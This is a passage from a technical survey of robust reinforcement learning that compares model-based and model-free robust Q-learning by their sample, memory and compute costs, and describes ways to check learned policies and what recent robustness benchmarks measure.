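$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau=\mathbb{E}_p\Bigl[\beta-\tfrac1\tau(\beta-V(s'))_+\Bigr].$$

In the running example, $\beta=5$, and next states with values 0, 5 and 10 contribute $-10$, 5 and 5, which gives an expected value of 2. The algorithm estimates the quantile on half of a batch and fits the Q-function to the resulting targets on the other half, then repeats this with a new batch.

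### Making the estimate insensitive to quantile errors

A more obvious estimator would add up the outcomes below the estimated quantile and divide by $\tau$. Suppose the next-state values are uniform between 0 and 10 and $\tau=1/3$, so the true quantile is 3.33 and the CVaR is 1.67. If the estimated quantile is 0.5 too high, the obvious estimator gives 2.20, an error of 0.54, while the formula above gives 1.63, an error of 0.04. Halving the quantile error would cut the formula's error to about 0.01.

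The formula is less sensitive to an error in the quantile because the true quantile maximises it. As with the dual variables in the trajectory methods, a small error lowers the estimate by an amount roughly proportional to the error's square, making it slightly too cautious.

If the distribution of next-state values is smooth near the quantile, the quantile estimate can converge as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$ without slowing an $n^{-1/2}$ rate for the Q-function. The running example lacks this smoothness because its formula has a kink at 5, and a quantile estimate of 5.5 lowers the CVaR from 2 to 1.75. The proof also assumes that the function class contains the robust update of each of its members, and that the data cover the states the policy visits in the worst-case model.

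Bennett and colleagues evaluate a given policy, whereas Bruns-Smith and Zhou had earlier used a similar insensitive target in a fitted Q-iteration that learns one. Bennett and colleagues also make the estimated return insensitive to errors in the Q-function. They estimate how often the policy would visit each state-action pair in the worst-case model, relative to the data, and use these ratios to weight the differences between targets and Q-values. If the Q-function is too high at some pairs, the weighted differences there are negative and cancel the error to first order. The final error then depends on products and squares of the separate errors, and the method gives a confidence interval for the worst-case return.

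The test used a synthetic control problem with 20,000 transitions and ten repetitions. The table gives 1,000 times the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case return.

| $\Lambda$ | Q-function only | Visit ratios only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 2.722 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 4.053 | 3.584 | 3.244 |
| 4 | 9.799 | 13.862 | 8.721 |
| 8 | 6.247 | 52.643 | 5.713 |

The combined estimator did best in every row. Without robustness ($\Lambda=1$), its error was almost fifty times smaller than that of the Q-function alone. For larger $\Lambda$, it beat the next best estimator by only about 10%, which is less than the variation between repetitions.

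## Comparing the costs and checking the learned policy

The methods described so far solve different problems from different data, so we cannot rank them by a single number. The table lists the main methods' requirements. Memory is the number of values stored for $S$ states and $A$ actions, and inner work is the part of the minimisation that must still be computed at each update.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Data | Memory | Inner work per update | Guarantee |
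|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on an estimated model (Shi and colleagues) | TV, chi-square | generative model | $S^2A$, fewer if sparse | exact, by sorting or a scalar search | finite-sample, near-optimal for TV |
| Roy and colleagues | fixed region, no probability limits | single trajectory | $SA$ | penalty from a formula | limit within a stated error, if $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$ |
| Wang and Zou | R-contamination | single trajectory | $SA$ | lowest value in the table | finite-sample |
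| Multilevel with threshold | TV, chi-square, KL | generative model | $SA$ | up to three scalar duals on a batch | finite-sample |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | KL | generative model | small multiple of $SA$ | scalar duals on small batches | finite-sample, small radius |
| Liang and colleagues | Cressie–Read | single trajectory | $4SA$ | one gradient step | convergence in the limit |
| Yang and colleagues | chi-square penalty | single trajectory | $2SA$ | one gradient step | finite-sample, slower rate |
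| Jiao and Li | TV | single trajectory or generative model | $11SA$ | comparison with two thresholds | finite-sample |
| Mandal and colleagues | chi-square | single trajectory | feature weights | gradient step, then a formula | finite-sample, up to approximation error |
| Zhang and colleagues | norm balls, no probability limits | fixed dataset | about $2SA$ | penalty from a formula | finite-sample, pessimistic |
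| Panaganti and colleagues | TV with a fail state | fixed dataset | two fitted functions and the data | one regression per round | finite-sample, if the data cover every policy |

For a KL set with a fixed radius and a single trajectory, the table lists no finite-sample guarantee, only convergence in the limit.

### A budget for a thousand states

An example problem has 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$, a TV radius of 0.1 and a target error of 0.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns can reach 100, but robust values differ by at most 9.2 between states.

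Up to constants and logarithms, the bound for model-based learning with a generative model is $4\times10^9$ draws, or 400,000 per state-action pair. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this bound for target errors up to $\sqrt{1/\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}$, which is 3.2 here. The bound for Jiao and Li's simulator version is $4\times10^{11}$ draws. Both bounds are a tenth of the corresponding bounds without robustness.

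The planner also has to run robust value iteration, whose error bound $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ falls below 0.5 after about 530 sweeps. For a TV uncertainty set, all 10,000 state-action pairs use the same ranking of states by value, so each sweep needs only one sort. Each pair then needs a single pass over its next states, which makes $10^7$ operations per sweep and about $5\times10^9$ in total. Counting the draws takes another $4\times10^9$ operations.

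| | Model-based | Jiao and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator draws | $4\times10^9$ | $4\times10^{11}$ |
| Stored numbers | $10^7$ | $10^5$ |
| Arithmetic operations | $10^{10}$ | at least $4\times10^{11}$ |

So in this case model-free learning saves memory, but not samples or arithmetic. At eight bytes per number, it reduces memory use from 80 megabytes to just under one. That might matter on a small embedded device, but it would hardly matter on a laptop.

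### Changing the assumptions

Model-free learning stops saving memory when transitions are sparse, as in the grids mentioned earlier. With five next states per action, the model and the model-free tables both hold about $10^5$ numbers. Planning then takes about $3\times10^7$ operations, and the model-free learner no longer has an advantage.

With a million states and dense transitions, the model has $10^{13}$ entries, or 80 terabytes, while the model-free tables fit in about a gigabyte. This is the best case for model-free learning, but its sample bound also rises to $4\times10^{14}$ transitions. A simulator that returns a million transitions per second would take almost 13 years to generate them. At that size most people would use function approximation, and neither tabular bound would apply.

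Weighted sets increase the computation needed for planning because each pair may need its own order of moves. With two distinct weights, the homotopy method of Ho and colleagues would take about $10^{11}$ operations over 530 sweeps. If every weight were different, it would take about $10^{14}$, well above the count for model-free learning. But model-free learning is not an alternative here, because redirecting next states to the worst one does not solve the weighted problem.

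The inner minimisation can be harder still when the uncertainty set has a more complicated shape. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) studies problems where several variables describe each state and the transition probabilities of each variable are uncertain. A joint probability is then a product of uncertain numbers, so sorting no longer finds the minimum. One aircraft problem has 11,153 states and 1.26 million transitions, about 1% of the possible pairs of states.

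| Method for the aircraft problem | Time (s) | Robust value, smallest uncertainty | Robust value, largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating the corners of the set | 1,011 to 3,095 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Interval arithmetic | 4 to 6 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| McCormick relaxation | 41 to 46 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Interval arithmetic bounds each product separately, which is fast but can give bounds that are far too loose. The McCormick relaxation replaces the products with linear constraints and lost no accuracy in the reported figures. Enumerating corners took up to 778 seconds even on a chain with 100 states, so the number of states is a poor predictor of running time. None of the model-free methods in the table has a guarantee for such uncertainty sets.

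State-rectangular sets, where the actions in a state share one budget, seem less of an obstacle than they once did. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives algorithms for sets based on norms and on divergences such as KL, and reports that they are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP methods.

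Trajectory data can change the sample counts for both kinds of learner. A model-based learner can count transitions along a trajectory, since each visit to a state-action pair gives another sample of the next state. The sample counts stay at roughly $4\times10^9$ and $4\times10^{11}$ if the behaviour policy visits all pairs equally often, but both rise a hundredfold if the rarest pair is visited once in a million steps. With equal visits and a mixing time of 1,000 steps, the correlation term in Jiao and Li's bound is about $10^9$ steps, which is below the main term of the model-free bound.

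A learner that must choose its own exploration faces a harder problem. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) warn in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that the number of samples can grow exponentially if nature may use next states that the nominal model never produces, because the learner cannot gather experience in those states. Under assumptions that exclude this, they list a tabular method whose bound comes to $4\times10^{11}$ steps in the example, taking episodes of 100 steps to match $\gamma=0.99$. Their own method has a tabular bound of $4\times10^{20}$, which is larger because its proof also covers general function classes.

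### Bounds are not run times

All the sample counts above are upper bounds, and a better proof can lower them without any change in the algorithm. Jiao and Li's table of earlier results lists two bounds from 2022 for planning on an estimated model with TV sets. In the worked example, these come to $4\times10^{17}$ and $4\times10^{15}$ draws, while the newer bound for the same approach is $4\times10^9$. If someone had compared methods by their bounds in 2022, model-based learning would have looked up to a hundred million times worse than it does now.

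Some bounds also fail simple tests. In their table, Ghosh and colleagues give an upper bound for KL sets that is proportional to the square of the radius. It goes to zero as the radius shrinks, but the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which still needs data. With the example's numbers, the upper bound is also lower than the KL lower bound in the same table, so at least one of the two cannot apply at this radius.

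Operation counts can mislead in the same way. At a billion operations per second, the $10^{14}$ operations for varied weights would take more than a day, but Ho and colleagues' partial policy iteration solved a 1,000-state inventory problem with varied weights in 7 seconds, at an even higher discount factor.

The lower bound for TV sets is firmer evidence, because it applies to every method and matches the model-based figure of $4\times10^9$ draws. On a particular problem, though, a model-free learner may come close to a model-based one, as it did in Liang and colleagues' grid experiment.

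### Comparing with robust value iteration

Because the bounds give little information about a particular run, the result needs checking. The most direct check is to run the learner on a problem small enough to solve exactly and compare the learned Q-table with the exact one, entry by entry.

Mandal and colleagues did this on their cliff-walking grid. They solved each inner minimisation to floating-point precision and stopped when a sweep changed no entry by more than $10^{-11}$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this puts the reference table within $10^{-10}$ of the exact solution. They then plotted the learner's largest error against the number of transitions, over 20 runs.

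A single state-action pair is a good first test. For the running example (values 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the estimate should settle at 4.5 for a TV radius of 0.2 and 4.94 for a chi-square radius of 0.16. The test takes minutes and catches uncorrected plug-in bias and mistakes in the definition of the radius, such as the misplaced factor of one half in the printed TV dual mentioned earlier.

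The full comparison can reveal unsuitable step sizes and errors that build up between states, but only for the cases that the small problem contains. A useful test problem includes an action with only one possible outcome, where the ratio in the chi-square gradient can become 0/0. It also includes an outcome whose probability is close to the TV radius, where the worst-case value has a kink, and a rare bad outcome. The robust and nominal models should rank some actions differently. If all actions have the same effect, the comparison can confirm the learned values but can't check the policy.

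The small problem can still be fairly large. If the transition probabilities are known, the planning in the worked budget takes seconds on an ordinary computer. This check doesn't show whether the learner saw enough data in the full problem, or whether its features are good enough there.

### Bounding the Q-error by the Bellman residual

When an exact solution is out of reach, the learned table still contains evidence about its own error. Apply the exact robust update $\mathcal T$ to the table once, and let $\rho$ be the largest change in any entry. This is the robust Bellman residual. If $Q^*$ is the robust Q-function, then

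$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert_\infty \le \lVert Q-\mathcal TQ\rVert_\infty+\lVert\mathcal TQ-\mathcal TQ^*\rVert_\infty \le \rho+\gamma\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert_\infty,$$

and therefore

$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert_\infty\le\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing a Q-error of at most 0.5 requires a residual of at most 0.005. A large residual $\rho$ means the error is large, because the error is at least $\rho/(1+\gamma)$.

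This check catches a learner that has stopped too early or converged to the solution of a different problem. For example, a learner that uses the one-draw TV estimate converges to the R-contamination solution. Its own updates then average to zero, but the exact TV update would still change the table. The check therefore can't reuse the learner's estimator, because it would then have the same bias and miss the error.

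The training loss cannot replace the residual as a check, because individual targets scatter around the correct value even when the table is perfect. In the running example, the redirected next-state value has a standard deviation of 4.2, far larger than any residual of interest.

However, computing $\mathcal T$ requires the nominal probabilities. If the learner has only a simulator, it can estimate the update for one pair at a time from a fresh batch of samples, without storing a full model. But the estimate has to be accurate to about 0.005. In the worked example, next-state values can have a standard deviation of up to 4.6, so this could take about 840,000 draws per pair, or $8\times10^9$ in total. Certifying the table could therefore take twice as many samples as the model-based bound gives for learning the policy.

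With function approximation there are usually too many pairs to check. The average residual over sampled pairs is useful for finding bugs, but it does not bound the largest error, which may be at an unsampled pair. The argument also relies on a rectangular set. Ho and colleagues cite a recent result that the (s,a)-rectangular and state-rectangular structures are essentially the only ones for which dynamic programming works in general.

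### From the Q-error to the policy

An accurate table matters only because of the policy it produces. Let $e$ be the largest error of any Q-value. In any state, the learned scores of the chosen action and of the best action may each be wrong by $e$, so the choice costs at most $2e$. If $v$ is the largest loss from following the greedy policy for good, then $v\le2e+\gamma v$, which gives

$$v\le\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

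Mandal and colleagues prove this for chi-square sets, and the argument holds for any (s,a)-rectangular set because it needs only the contraction property. Under this bound, a Q-error that looks small can be too large to support any claim about the policy. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 200, so a Q-error of 0.5 gives a bound of 100, which is the highest return possible.

This also means that the worked budget favours model-free learning more than it first appears to. The model-based bound guarantees a policy within 0.5 of the optimum, whereas Jiao and Li's bound guarantees Q-values within 0.5. To guarantee the same for the policy, this formula requires a Q-error of 0.0025, which would raise the bound 40,000-fold to $1.6\times10^{16}$ draws. The number of draws actually needed is probably much lower, because Q-errors rarely combine in the worst-case way the formula assumes.

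A measured residual $\rho$ gives a tighter bound on the policy's loss when used directly than when first converted into a bound on the Q-error. The greedy policy already takes the maximising action, so applying its own robust update to the learned table gives the same result as applying the optimal update. The table is therefore within $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of both the policy's true worst-case values and the optimal ones, so the policy's loss is at most $2\rho/(1-\gamma)$. With a residual of 0.005, this bound is 1, compared with 100 when going through the Q-error.

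Errors that are equal across all entries of the table do not harm the policy. If every entry is 5 too high, the residual is 0.05 and the Q-error is 5, but the policy is still optimal. A refined bound accounts for this. If the exact update changes every entry by between $a$ and $b$, the loss is at most $(b-a)/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero in this example.

If one action's learned score in a state is more than $2e$ above all the others, it is certainly the right action there. More data could change the policy only in states with smaller gaps. None of these bounds can be used to check whether the uncertainty set describes the real risks.

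### Evaluating the policy in changed environments

One can compute a fixed policy's worst-case return directly by repeating the robust update with only the actions the policy chooses. In the worked example this takes about $5\times10^8$ operations, a tenth of what planning takes. The minimising transition probabilities from the last update form the worst transition model in the set for this policy.

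If the learned table predicts a clearly higher return than this calculation gives, the learner has overestimated the policy's worst-case return. Each policy has to be evaluated under its own worst-case model. For example, the worst model for a robot walking along a cliff might push it downwards at the edge, which would hardly affect a robot that takes a detour. Evaluating the detour under that model could therefore give a higher return than the detour's own worst case.

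Most experiments instead use hand-picked perturbations, such as a higher slip probability. These are easier to interpret, but they can miss the worst case even inside the uncertainty set. In the cliff-walking grid of Mandal and colleagues, the robot slips with probability 0.1, split equally among the three unintended directions, so beside the cliff it has a 0.033 chance of slipping over the edge. Raising the overall slip probability to 0.195, the highest value that the chi-square radius allows, increases this chance to 0.065. But if slips towards the edge are made more likely than the others, the same radius allows a chance of up to 0.090. A policy that does well when slips are uniform may therefore still do badly against the uncertainty set it was trained for.

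The worst-case model may be implausible, with a different kind of disturbance in every state. A policy with an excellent guarantee can therefore be needlessly conservative in all the environments anyone expects. Testing under hand-picked perturbations reveals this, so it is necessary alongside the worst-case test. Small differences between policies are easier to detect when all the policies face the same random events. In their pendulum experiment, Mandal and colleagues used the same initial states and actuator faults for every method and compared returns within each training seed.

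In a large simulator, nobody can compute the exact worst case. A trained adversary can search for it but may miss the most harmful choice, so the return it produces is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Neither the exact computation nor the adversary covers changes that the designer did not think of.

### Comparing with ordinary Q-learning at a shorter discount

Part of a robust learner's advantage may come only from a shorter horizon, so the last check is to run ordinary Q-learning with discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, or $\gamma(1-R)$ for R-contamination.

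This comparison requires little extra work. In the worked example, the shorter discount is 0.891, and the bound for ordinary Q-learning falls to about $3\times10^8$ draws. The comparison may need no extra data, because robust and ordinary learners sample the nominal environment in the same way. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, they differ only in how they measure performance. If experimenters tried several radii for the robust learner, they should also try several discounts for the baseline, so that the robust learner doesn't benefit from more tuning.

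If the two policies do equally well in every test, the claimed robustness is probably a horizon effect. But a tie may also mean that the tests included no choice between a risky action and a safe one, so a test environment should contain such choices, like the earlier pair of actions with equal nominal means. If the robust learner does better, the remaining gain could still come from better exploration or a more stable implementation, which the other checks would have to rule out.

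### What recent benchmarks measure

Direct comparisons between model-based and model-free robust Q-learning are still rare. Recent benchmarks cover a much wider range of algorithms, mostly deep ones for simulated robots. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provides more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. It tests general algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep method, and finds clear deficiencies in current algorithms.

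*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It implements 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms and tests them under 273 perturbations in total. The main experiment covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 perturbations in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Each result uses five training seeds and 20 evaluation episodes per condition. Scores are scaled so that two reference returns for each task equal 0 and 100, and a policy can score outside that range.

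On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest perturbations but only 5.1 points higher under the strongest, where robustness matters most. Both groups scored lower as the perturbations grew. The strongest perturbations may be outside the range the robust algorithms were designed for.

Of the methods explained above, the library includes only the robust fitted Q-iteration of Panaganti and colleagues. The learners trained on fixed datasets mostly performed about as well as their non-robust base algorithms, whereas those that interacted with an environment often gained much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the datasets may not cover the tested perturbations, and that conservative updates may limit the gains.

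For changes in the dynamics, randomly varying the simulator's physical parameters during training worked best when the agent could interact with the environment. With fixed datasets, learning a generative model of the dynamics and training on its predictions worked best. Neither approach computes a worst case over an uncertainty set. Both use more information about the dynamics than model-free robust Q-learning does, which is consistent with the worked budget, although the benchmark was not designed to test this.

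An algorithm's stated purpose was a poor predictor of where it performed well. For example, a method that trains against distorted observations also did best when actions were perturbed. When Chen and colleagues combined several perturbations, the strongest algorithm of each type fell below half of its normal score. In the locomotion task, delays alone reduced the score by about two-thirds. A designer who chose the uncertainty set to cover changes in friction or mass would probably not have accounted for delays.

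Checking only the return can also miss a failure. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two policies both reached 99.6% performance, but one stayed within its limit on joint movement in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

The benchmark resembles the hand-picked half of the evaluation described above. It does not compute each policy's worst-case return over a stated set, and its standard baselines do not seem to include the same algorithm with a shorter discount. The average lead of 5 to 10 points is good evidence that robust training helps under these perturbations, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from solving the inner minimisation.
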